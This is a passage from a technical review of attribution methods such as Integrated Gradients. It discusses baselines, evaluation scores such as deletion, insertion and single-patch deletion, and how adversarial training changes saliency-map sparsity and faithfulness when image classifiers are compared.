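because the differences between input and baseline are the same, as are the gradients at corresponding points on the two lines. The equation holds for any shift $m$, including a pattern. Tan nevertheless reports that the correction failed for a cross-shaped shift. One possible reason is that a convolutional filter uses the same constant at every position and so cannot cancel a pattern exactly, in which case the two networks would no longer compute the same function.

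The remedy is to define the baseline in the original units, such as raw pixel values, and apply each model's own preprocessing to it. This works for changes of scale as well as shifts. If $z = 2x - 1$ and the model is $f(z) = z + 1$, the output is again $2x$. The black baseline $x = 0$ becomes $z = -1$, and at $x = 1$ IG gives 2 as before. Shifting the input does not change the plain gradient, but rescaling does. In this example, the gradient is 1 with respect to $z$ and 2 with respect to $x$. To compare gradients, the researcher therefore has to treat preprocessing as part of the model and differentiate with respect to the raw input.

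Attributions from language models are harder to match because the models may split text into different tokens. One model may split "unhappily" into "un" and "happily", with attributions of 0.5 and 0.4, while another may split it into "unhapp" and "ily", with attributions of 0.8 and 0.1. Adding the signed attributions within the word gives 0.9 for both models and preserves completeness. If a token crosses a word boundary, the comparison has to use a longer unit, such as a phrase.

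The baseline is harder to keep fixed. Two models can both use the zero vector, but their embedding spaces are unrelated. The usual justification for the zero vector is that training gives unimportant words short vectors, and this may be true of only one of the models. Using the padding token can also be a problem, even when the models share a tokenizer, because further training may change its embedding. The researcher then has to choose between keeping the same token, whose vector differs between the models, and keeping the same vector, which no longer belongs to that token in both models, and report the choice.

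### The case for giving each model its own baseline

If the same image means different things to different models, perhaps the baseline should have the same meaning for each model instead. Tan argues that black can be informative for a model, for example a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. Tan's baseline is the input for which the model is least certain:

$$x' = \arg\max_z H(P(z)), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_c P_c \log P_c$$

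The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes are equally likely. Tan tested the idea on artificial tables with known relevant features, trying only baselines with the same value for every feature. The IG attributions were closest to the correct ones when the baseline was near the point of highest entropy. On handwritten digits, the best baseline nearly coincided with that point for two networks but only shifted toward it for two others. The digit result is weaker evidence because Tan had no correct attributions to compare against and used the combined maps of several attribution methods instead.

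FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek's variant of IG, defines its baseline by a fixed prediction instead of a fixed image. It changes the input in small steps to move the model's probabilities toward an even split between the classes, then integrates the gradients along this path. The target is the same for every model, but each model has its own path and final image. The path may stop before the probabilities are even, and the attributions then explain the change from the point where it stopped.

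An even prediction does not determine the logit either. The probabilities are equal whether the logits are all 0 or all 5. For an input whose logit is 8, the attributions would sum to 8 in the first case and 3 in the second. Subtracting the average logit from each logit removes this difference, because the result is zero whenever the prediction is even.

Cui and Fan instead propose choosing a baseline image, normally black, and accepting whatever the model outputs for it, because they consider it almost impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. This overstates the difficulty, since gradient-based searches like Tan's do find inputs with nearly the desired output. The greater problem is that many inputs produce such an output, so a search could find different baselines for two identical models and give them different attributions.

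Repeating the search on the same model shows how much of a difference between models could come from the search alone. This variation may be small, as it was for the learned baselines in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*. But even a perfectly repeatable search gives different baselines for different models, so the comparison still mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the baseline.

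Model-specific baselines are appropriate when the question is specific to each model. Suppose two lenders use different models, and an applicant wants to know what put the application above each lender's threshold. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* uses such a threshold as the neutral output that defines its baseline. In its tests on an artificial dataset and on credit card data, only the baseline chosen this way made the models' confidence fall steadily to zero as features were removed. The final value of zero largely follows from the choice of baseline, because removed features are replaced with values from an input for which the model is undecided.

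A shared baseline is the better primary choice for measuring the effect of a training regime, because only the model changes. A model-specific baseline can still serve as a check if the researcher computes both models' attributions from both baselines, as in the table for models A and B. If the background receives more attribution in model B than in model A with both baselines, the difference does not depend on which of the two is used. Picard and colleagues found very different neutral images for nine networks, which is a reason to make this check, though they designed those images as replacement values for deletion tests.

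### A procedure for comparing regimes

1. Before looking at any maps, choose the explained output, the features, one primary method, one primary baseline and the quantity to compare, such as the share of attribution on the background.
2. Train at least five models per regime with different seeds, and keep the architecture, data and other training settings the same unless they are part of the regime.
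3. Define the baseline in raw input values. Record every model's output at the baseline and check that the number of steps is sufficient for every model.
4. Compute attributions for all models on the same test inputs, with the same treatment of signs and scale. Estimate the difference between regimes after allowing for retraining noise.
5. Repeat the whole comparison with at least two other baselines and one other base method, changing them for all models together.
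6. Report every result, with its size and direction, including those that disagree with the primary one.

For images, the other baselines could be a blurred copy of the input and a set of training examples, which have different weaknesses from a black image. If the baseline is random, every model has to get the same random draws. If two identical models output $x$ and each gets its own baseline drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the difference between their attributions has a standard deviation of 0.82. With shared draws, the difference is exactly zero.

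The same rule can also produce slightly different baselines. The study of brain recordings tested a zero baseline and a noise baseline, but the noise had the mean and variance of each fold's training data, so it varied slightly between folds. For a comparison of regimes, it would be safer to calculate the mean and variance once and use them for every model.

The second base method should rest on different assumptions from the first. If the first is IG, occlusion is a better second method than Guided IG, because occlusion does not use gradients and Guided IG shares most of IG's assumptions. The value that replaces occluded features must also be the same for all models.

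Agreement across baselines is useful even when the size of the difference varies. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* compared its models using two baselines and found that adversarially trained models had more coherent maps with both. The choice of baseline is therefore less likely to have caused the difference, although coherence is only a visual judgement. Results from several baselines come from the same trained models, so they are not independent confirmations, and testing three baselines on one model per regime does not replace training more models.

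If changing the baseline reverses the direction of the comparison, that may reveal something about the models. For example, suppose model C computes $x$, model D computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$, and both are explained at $x = 1$.

| Shared baseline | Model C | Model D | Difference (D minus C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

Both rows are correct. Model D ignores the feature below 0.8 and responds steeply above 0.8, while C responds evenly throughout. Saying that D relies more, or less, on the feature than C would be misleading without stating the baseline. The researcher should report the reversal rather than average the two differences, which would give zero and hide it. The researcher should also plot both models' outputs as the feature changes, which shows the cause directly.

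The repetitions take a lot of compute but are manageable for small image networks. Two regimes with five models each, three baselines, 1,000 images and 200 steps require six million gradient evaluations for IG. If that is too many, using fewer images is better than training only one model per regime, because testing more images cannot reveal whether a difference would persist after retraining.

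## Which quality scores can be compared between models

A researcher who uses the same method and baseline for every model can tell whether two training regimes lead to different attributions, but not whether the attributions describe one model more faithfully than the other. Deletion and insertion scores can mislead when used to compare faithfulness between models, even if they rank methods well on a single model.

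### Confidence changes the area under the curve

Deletion and insertion scores average a model's output as pixels are removed or restored, so a model with lower outputs throughout gets lower scores on both, however good its attributions are.

Suppose model A outputs the probability $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$ and model B always outputs 60% of that. At $(1, 1, 1)$, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.54. With a baseline of zero, IG gives every feature's exact contribution in both models and ranks the features in the same order.

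| | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.19 | B |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.35 | A |

B scores better on deletion and A scores better on insertion, although both attributions are perfect. The scores can still be used to compare methods on a single model, because they all depend on the same outputs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, uses areas under probability curves to compare attribution methods on two vision transformers. The areas can rank the methods within each transformer, but differences between the transformers also reflect how confident each one is.

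### Standard and robust networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this effect in a large experiment. They took five architectures, each in a standard version and an adversarially trained ("robust") version, and added two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. On these 12 ImageNet networks they tested nine methods:

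- **Gradient-based:** the plain gradient, IG and SHAP.
- **Based on the last convolutional layer:** Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which works only on some architectures.
- **Based on altered images:** RISE, LIME, and two methods that search for a mask with a large effect on the output (Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation).

Besides deletion and insertion, they used two localization scores. The Pointing Game counts a map as correct if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object. Weakly supervised localization turns the map into a box and counts it as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is more than half of the two boxes' combined area. For each architecture, the main comparison used 2,000 images that both versions classified correctly.

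Even on these images, the robust networks were much less confident:

| Architecture | Confidence, standard | Confidence, robust | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 | 0.41 | 56.6% | 39.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 | 0.49 | 69.8% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 76.2% | 56.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 77.1% | 66.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 71.9% | 50.4% |

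With all three groups of methods, robust networks had better deletion scores and standard networks had better insertion scores. Average confidence and average deletion area had a rank correlation of 0.88 across networks, and the correlation across single images was 0.78. Deletion and insertion areas had a correlation of 0.86, so a map that did well on one score tended to do badly on the other.

The two networks trained on mixed images help separate the effect of confidence on the deletion score from that of robustness. They were far more robust than the standard ResNet-50, with accuracies of 69% and 74% under adversarial attack, compared with 0.35%. But their confidence was similar (0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.89), and so were their deletion scores. This is consistent with confidence, rather than robustness, driving the score.

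On localization, however, robust networks scored significantly better with the three gradient-based methods, while the other groups of methods showed no significant difference. Localization does not depend directly on confidence, so the improvement more likely comes from the maps. The gradient maps of robust networks match human boxes better, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. The comparison for methods based on altered images has a further weakness, because Nourelahi and colleagues tuned those methods separately for each network, so the settings could differ between the standard and robust versions.

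Averaged over the ten standard and robust networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three on all four scores. The researchers advise against using the deletion and insertion scores to compare models that differ in confidence.

### Dividing the curves by a reference

Dividing each curve by the model's output for the full image corrects for differences in height, but not in shape. This is enough for models A and B above, whose deletion areas both become 0.35. Usually, though, confidence also changes the shape of a curve, because the softmax is not linear.

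Suppose a two-class model has the logit $4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 3$ for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Halving both logits makes the model less confident without changing any predicted label. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table gives deletion scores at $(1, 1, 1)$, with features removed in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, and compares them with a rank correlation.

| Score | Original | Logits halved | 1 added to logits |
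|---|---|---|---|
| Area, probability | 0.378 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Area, probability divided by its full-image value | 0.385 | 0.492 | 0.385 |
| Area, logit divided by its full-image value | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.100 |
| Rank correlation between attributions and logit drops | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the normalized logit in the third row. Halving the logits doesn't change this score, but adding a constant does. The score can also fall below 0 or above 1, and it becomes unstable when the full-image logit is close to zero.

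*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) uses a different reference, a map of random noise. It records accuracy instead of probability and divides each curve by the curve for the random map. Accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, so halving all the logits leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the random curve corrects for differences in how much accuracy models lose when pixels are missing in general. For example, if accuracy falls to 30% with an attribution map and to 60% with a random one, the normalized value is 0.5.

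This correction fails when random removal already brings accuracy close to chance. Suppose removing features in the order given by a perfect map reduces each of two ten-class models to the chance accuracy of 10%. If random removal leaves the fragile model at 20% and the sturdy one at 60%, their normalized values are 0.5 and 0.17. The sturdy model's lower value makes its attributions appear more faithful, although both models had perfect maps.

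Normalization did not make deletion and insertion agree either. Nielsen and colleagues compared a standard ResNet18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian neural network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM ranked first of six methods on insertion for all three networks, but last or second to last on deletion. IG ranked first or second on deletion and last or second to last on insertion.

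They therefore proposed a score of their own, which removes no pixels. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map $a$ to the image,

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a,$$

and counts a faster fall in accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. By this score, no type of model was consistently more explainable across methods and datasets, although the Bayesian network did best when they used the plain gradient.

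This step is close to an adversarial attack, so maps score well if they point in a direction that changes the output quickly. In a linear model, that direction is the gradient, whereas IG's attributions also contain the feature values. The score therefore favours the gradient over a method that correctly divides up the output. It would also be a poor way to compare training regimes that include adversarial training, because that training makes a model's output less sensitive to such steps.

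### A score based on the order of patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid output areas altogether. Their in-domain single-deletion score divides each image into $P$ patches, normally 16 in a four-by-four grid. The tester removes one patch at a time, records the drop in the logit, and checks whether the attributions put the patches in the same order. If $a_{n,m}$ is the sum of the attributions in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch, the score over $N$ images is

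$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\Big( \big(a_{n,m}\big)_{m=1}^{P},\; \big(f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big)_{m=1}^{P} \Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Here is an example with four patches:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the logit | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of attributions | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attributions swap the two most important patches, so the correlation is 0.8. If another model's logits are half as large, its drops are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the correlation is still 0.8. Adding a constant to the logit doesn't change the correlation because the constant cancels in each drop. Adding an amount that varies with the input can still change the order of the drops, unless the tester subtracts the average logit.

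An image with a missing patch would normally be out of distribution, so Hesse and colleagues fine-tune each network for 30 epochs on a set of images in which half have one random patch replaced. The test also uses both kinds of image, comparing each original with 16 altered versions. Unlike ROAR, this needs only one fine-tuned network per model for all attribution methods. The position of the missing patch is random, so it contains no information about the class.

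Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on complete images only from 76.1% to 76.9%, but raised its accuracy on images without their most damaging patch from 41.9% to 54.0%. To check that the network still behaved similarly, the researchers compared its predicted probabilities before and after fine-tuning. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

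The ranking of methods was stable across fine-tuning seeds and replacement values. Rankings from five fine-tuning seeds had correlations of at least 0.996. Every run started from a pre-trained network, so these correlations do not measure the noise from training a network from scratch. Switching the replacement value from zeros to random noise or a blurred image, with new fine-tuning each time, gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. These rankings are much steadier than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues, though they cover only three replacement values.

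### Results for methods and network designs

Hesse and colleagues scored 23 methods, counting two networks designed to be explainable and two methods that work only on transformers. These are the scores on ResNet-50 of the methods for which signs matter:

| Method | Signed | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| IG, uniform noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
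| IG with SmoothGrad-Squared | – | 0.075 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.065 |
| Plain gradient | – | 0.127 |

Grad-CAM and its close variant XGrad-CAM both scored 0.236, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.213 and Layer-CAM scored 0.192. Adding SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM++ lowered its score to 0.102. RISE scored 0.131 with black as its replacement value and 0.065 with uniform noise.

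IG did better with the noise baseline even though the test replaced patches with zeros. In a linear model, the zero baseline would have got the best possible score, so the result reflects how far the network is from linear. Fine-tuning also affected which method came first. Without it, Grad-CAM led with 0.342 and IG with the noise baseline scored 0.261.

Taking absolute values of the attributions lowered the scores of the better IG versions but raised them on a standard deletion test. Hesse and colleagues suspect that signs matter more when the altered image is close to the original. When they recomputed the attributions after every removal step of the deletion test, the signed versions improved on that test too.

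The two explainable networks scored higher than any method on the ordinary ResNet-50. B-cos, a modified ResNet-50, reached 0.314, and BagNet-33 reached 0.797. BagNet's high score is not surprising, because it adds up evidence from small regions that it evaluates separately, which is almost exactly what a test of single patches assumes.

The researchers then changed the network and watched whether most methods' scores rose or fell:

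| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) instead of ResNet-50 | Lower |
| More layers (ResNet with 18, 50, 101 and 152) | Lower with each increase |
| Wider layers | Lower for almost all methods |
| No batch normalization (a step that rescales activations) | Higher for all methods |
| No remaining bias terms either (the constants added in each layer) | Higher again for almost all methods |
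| Explaining the probability after the softmax instead of the logit | Lower for almost all methods |

VGG networks showed the same pattern for depth, bias terms, batch normalization and the softmax. More accurate networks also tended to score lower, which Hesse and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The evidence for a general trade-off is limited because most of the networks are ResNet variants.

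### Reading a difference in the score

Fine-tuning is the main obstacle to using this score to compare training regimes. The score measures the fine-tuned network, and its similarity to the original was checked only for standard ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks. Thirty epochs of ordinary training could weaken the effects of adversarial training, and so reduce the difference being studied. It would be safer to fine-tune each model using its original training method, with images with missing patches added, and then check that the robust model is still robust. Reporting scores both with and without fine-tuning would also show how much the conclusion depends on it.

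The patches are also coarse. Each one measures 56 by 56 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so a map can highlight the wrong pixels within a patch and still get a perfect score. Smaller patches made the task too hard. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, although the ranking of methods still had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking with 16 patches.

Removing one patch at a time misses cues that can replace each other, like the cat's two ears. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification, as they did with FunnyBirds, and it is reasonable for ranking methods on one model. It can bias comparisons between models, however. If a training regime teaches a network to use several alternative cues, the drop from removing each patch is smaller. The ranking of small drops changes easily, so the network's score may fall even if its attributions are no worse.

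*DECAF* (You, 2026), a later study, shows more clearly how the task differs between networks. For each network, it ran the test on those of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly. Its ResNet-50 scores for IG were within 0.003 of the published ones.

| Ranking of patches | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.194 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
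| IG, uniform noise baseline | 0.252 | 0.494 | 0.137 |
| Absolute size of the true logit change | 0.378 | 0.673 | 0.062 |

The last row ranks patches by the absolute values of the logit changes that serve as the correct answer. This ranking would score 1 if removing a patch always lowered the logit. It scored only 0.062 on the transformer, so removing a patch often raised the logit. A method without negative values, such as Grad-CAM, cannot represent this, so the missing signs may explain part of its lower score on a transformer. They don't explain all of it, because IG has signs and also scored low there.

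You's results also show that the test favours methods that use the same kind of removal. KernelSHAP, which removed the same patches as the test, averaged 0.447 over the three networks, compared with 0.379 for You's own method, DECAF. On FunnyBirds, where the test replaced bird parts in ways that neither method had used, DECAF scored higher, with 0.406 compared with 0.299 for KernelSHAP. A comparison of models that relies on KernelSHAP should therefore include a test with a different replacement.

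### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Even if scores are not comparable between models, the ranking of the methods might be. A researcher could then choose the best method on one network and use it on all the others. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Meta-Rank benchmark, which tests this with eight methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets. In each of the 26 test cases, the researchers removed either the most or the least relevant pixels first.

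For three of the networks on three of the datasets, they compared the rankings pair by pair and called a correlation above 0.8 strong. Only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks showed a strong correlation, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on photographs of food. So did 5 of 18 comparisons between datasets and none of the nine between the two removal orders. ROAD's way of filling in pixels did not help, since none of the correlations between four test cases was strong.

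The rankings were much more stable within one training run. For a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, the final ranking differed only slightly from those at epochs 100 and 150. This shows that rankings stabilize as a network converges, but they could still differ after training with a new seed.

Duan and colleagues combine the test cases into one leaderboard. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, their scores should differ by $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, which is 1.2 for 20 wins out of 26. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, IG second with 2.07, and deconvolution last with −3.97. But gradient times input was one of the weaker methods for ResNet-50 on the single-deletion score. An overall leaderboard also doesn't show differences between networks, which matter when comparing attributions across networks.

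*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to transformers, testing 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven newer designs. It ranked the methods on each network by their Pointing Game scores on 1,000 images. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, was 0.17. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 scored by a random point.

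Part of the apparent success came from the score, because the boxes were so large and central that many maps came close to a perfect result. When the researchers instead measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60 on any network, and a variant of SmoothGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the results don't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

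Nishankar and colleagues' results for a score called faithfulness correlation show that a correlation is not automatically a useful measure. For each image, they altered 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each under half a percent of the image, and correlated the attributions of those pixels with the change in output. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between methods across the networks (p = 0.57). They describe the values as noise because single images varied by about 0.23. With 1,000 images, however, the standard error of an average is less than 0.01, so some of the differences between methods on individual networks are probably real, but they do not favour the same methods from one network to the next.

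## What comparisons of training regimes have found

Adversarial training changes attribution maps more visibly than most other training regimes do. A gradient map of an ordinary image classifier looks like scattered dots, while the map of an adversarially trained one often shows the outline of the object. This was a side effect of training meant to stop small changes in the input from changing the prediction.

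### Why the maps look cleaner

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its robustness at $x$ is the distance to the nearest input with the other label, which is $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert$. Because $w$ is also the gradient, the same expression measures how closely the gradient resembles the image. They call it the alignment:

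$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}$$

For the input $(2, 1)$, the alignment is 1 with the weights $(4, -3)$ and 2 with the weights $(3, 4)$. The highest possible value is 2.24, the length of the input, and it requires weights proportional to the input. Among these classifiers, a more robust one therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image.

To test this on networks, they penalized the squared length of the loss gradient during training, which makes a network more robust. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of the penalty. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on the digits it rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, images with greater robustness did not have greater alignment, so the linear explanation holds for averages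 on ImageNet but not for individual photographs.

Other researchers focus on sparsity, the concentration of an attribution on few features. The usual measure is the Gini index. If $|a|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute attribution among $d$ features,

$$G(a) = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|a|_{(k)}}{\sum_i |a_i|} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 for four equal attributions, 0.625 for the attributions 0, 0, 1 and 3, and 0.75 when only one of four attributions is nonzero. That last value is the maximum for four features, and the maximum approaches 1 as the number of features grows. The index ignores which features have the large values, so shuffling all the pixels of a map doesn't change its score.

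Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed one-layer models in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. If an adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change moves each feature against its weight, which lowers the score for the correct class by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A step of adversarial training then changes $w_i$ roughly in proportion to $s_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$'s association with the label. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two features have positive weights and strengths of 0.5 and 0.03. Ordinary training raises their weights by 0.5 and 0.03 units, whereas adversarial training raises the first weight by 0.4 units and lowers the second by 0.07, towards zero.

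Sparse weights lead to sparse IG attributions in such a model. If $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, IG has the exact solution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[f(x) - f(x')\big]\, \frac{w_i (x_i - x'_i)}{w \cdot (x - x')}$$

so a feature with a weight near zero gets an attribution near zero.

In their experiments, adversarial training also made IG and SHAP attributions sparser for convolutional networks trained on images of digits and clothing, with little or no loss of accuracy when $\varepsilon$ was well chosen. A penalty on $\sum_i |w_i|$ worked almost as well for logistic regression. It worked much less well for the convolutional networks at equal accuracy, so the sparse attributions of those networks do not simply come from sparse weights.

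*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the gradient instead. If an adversary can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most about $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial f/\partial x_i|$. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ both have length 1, but their sums are 1 and 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for the one that uses a single feature. The paper proves a version of this for two-class ReLU networks with two layers of weights. As the data and the width grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at suitable rates, training selects a classifier that, among those with the lowest loss, minimizes this penalty plus a measure of complexity. The theorem applies to a training objective that matches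 adversarial training exactly for one loss and approximately for others.

The argument depends on limiting the change to each feature separately. If the limit is instead on the total Euclidean length of the change, the penalty applies to the gradient's Euclidean length, and $(1, 0)$ has no advantage. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* used a Euclidean limit and still found sharper maps of skin lesions. A preference for sparse gradients therefore cannot fully explain cleaner maps.

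Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give a geometric explanation in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. "Normal" means perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In a linear classifier the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere, but in a network it may point in a different direction from the perpendicular at the nearest boundary. They show that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradients at the input and at the nearest boundary point differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the two points. Gradient maps therefore describe the nearby boundary better when the network's gradient varies slowly.

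On ImageNet, the average difference between the gradients at the image and at the boundary was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50 and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the difference also depends on the gradients' lengths. Suppose the gradient is $(4, 0)$ at the image and $(0, 4)$ at the boundary, a difference of 5.66. Dividing all the model's logits by ten changes no predicted label and reduces the difference to 0.57, although the gradients are still at right angles. Lunk and colleagues confirmed experimentally that adversarial training shrinks gradients. Comparing the angles between gradients would separate changes in direction from changes in length.

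Wang and colleagues also compared the maps with boxes around the objects. With adversarial training, the share of positive IG attribution inside the box rose from 50% to 65%, but a score for the overlap between the box and the positively attributed pixels stayed almost the same (0.34 and 0.33). For their own variant of IG, which uses the nearest point on the decision boundary as its baseline, the share rose from 54% to 74%. That comparison changes the baseline along with the model, since the boundary point was on average 0.55 away from the image for the standard network and 2.62 away for the robust one.

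### A better explanation or a simpler model?

A cleaner map can mean that the attribution method describes the model more faithfully, or only that the model has become simpler. For example, at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the IG attributions have a Gini index of 0.28 for the linear model $x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 0.3x_3 + 0.3x_4$ and 0.75 for the model $x_1$. Both attributions are exactly right, and the second is sparser because its model uses one feature.

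Much of the noise in an ordinary network's gradient map is probably faithful to the network in the same way. Adversarial attacks follow the gradient and change the prediction by altering many pixels slightly, so the network really is sensitive to those pixels. When adversarial training removes this sensitivity, the noise disappears from the map.

The gradient may also better approximate the effect of larger input changes if the network becomes more linear. Etmann and colleagues wrote the difference between two logits of a ReLU network as the sum of gradient times input plus a term that is constant near the image. The first term's share of their bound on robustness grew from under 55% to almost 85% as the ImageNet networks became more robust. On the digits the share fell, so this benefit is not general.

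Sparsity can result from an error. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes generated images as baselines for IG, found that IG with a zero baseline was about as sparse as the best methods tested. The researchers suspect this was partly because the zero baseline wrongly hid some key features.

In the skin-lesion study, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, some maps from the robust networks highlighted hairs or dark regions of the photograph. The study presents these as failures of the maps, but they could be correct maps of a network that relies on hairs. Removing the hairs from the photographs and running the network again would help determine whether it does. The study judged its maps only by eye. Moderate adversary strengths gave the most coherent maps, and the strongest adversary made them noisy again.

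### Three regimes with the same methods and baseline

In the comparison described earlier, Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with a smoothing block, using the same attribution methods and zero baseline for all three. The smoothing block comes after the network's first block. It blurs each grid of activations, recombines the blurred grids with learned weights and adds the result to the original activations. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNette.

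Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Accuracy under attack rose to 67.7%, 54.3% and 12.2%, respectively. The ImageNette network lost about a quarter of its accuracy and was still far from robust, so it is a poor test of how robustness affects attributions.

Each cell below gives averages over the 1,000 shared test images for ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. Relative output stability divides the percentage change in the attributions by the change in the logits, so lower is better. The ROAD score is the average drop as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better.

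| Dataset and method | Gini index | Relative output stability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 |
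| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |
| ImageNette, IG | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the attributions sparser in all six rows. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, sparsity increased less for IG than for the gradient. The baseline may be part of the reason on Fashion-MNIST, where the black background behind the clothing gets no IG attribution under any regime. The ordinary network's IG maps were therefore already sparse, which left less room for an increase.

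The maps also became more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing made them more stable still. Adversarial training worsened relative output stability in all six rows, and smoothing recovered part of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sparsity and stability.

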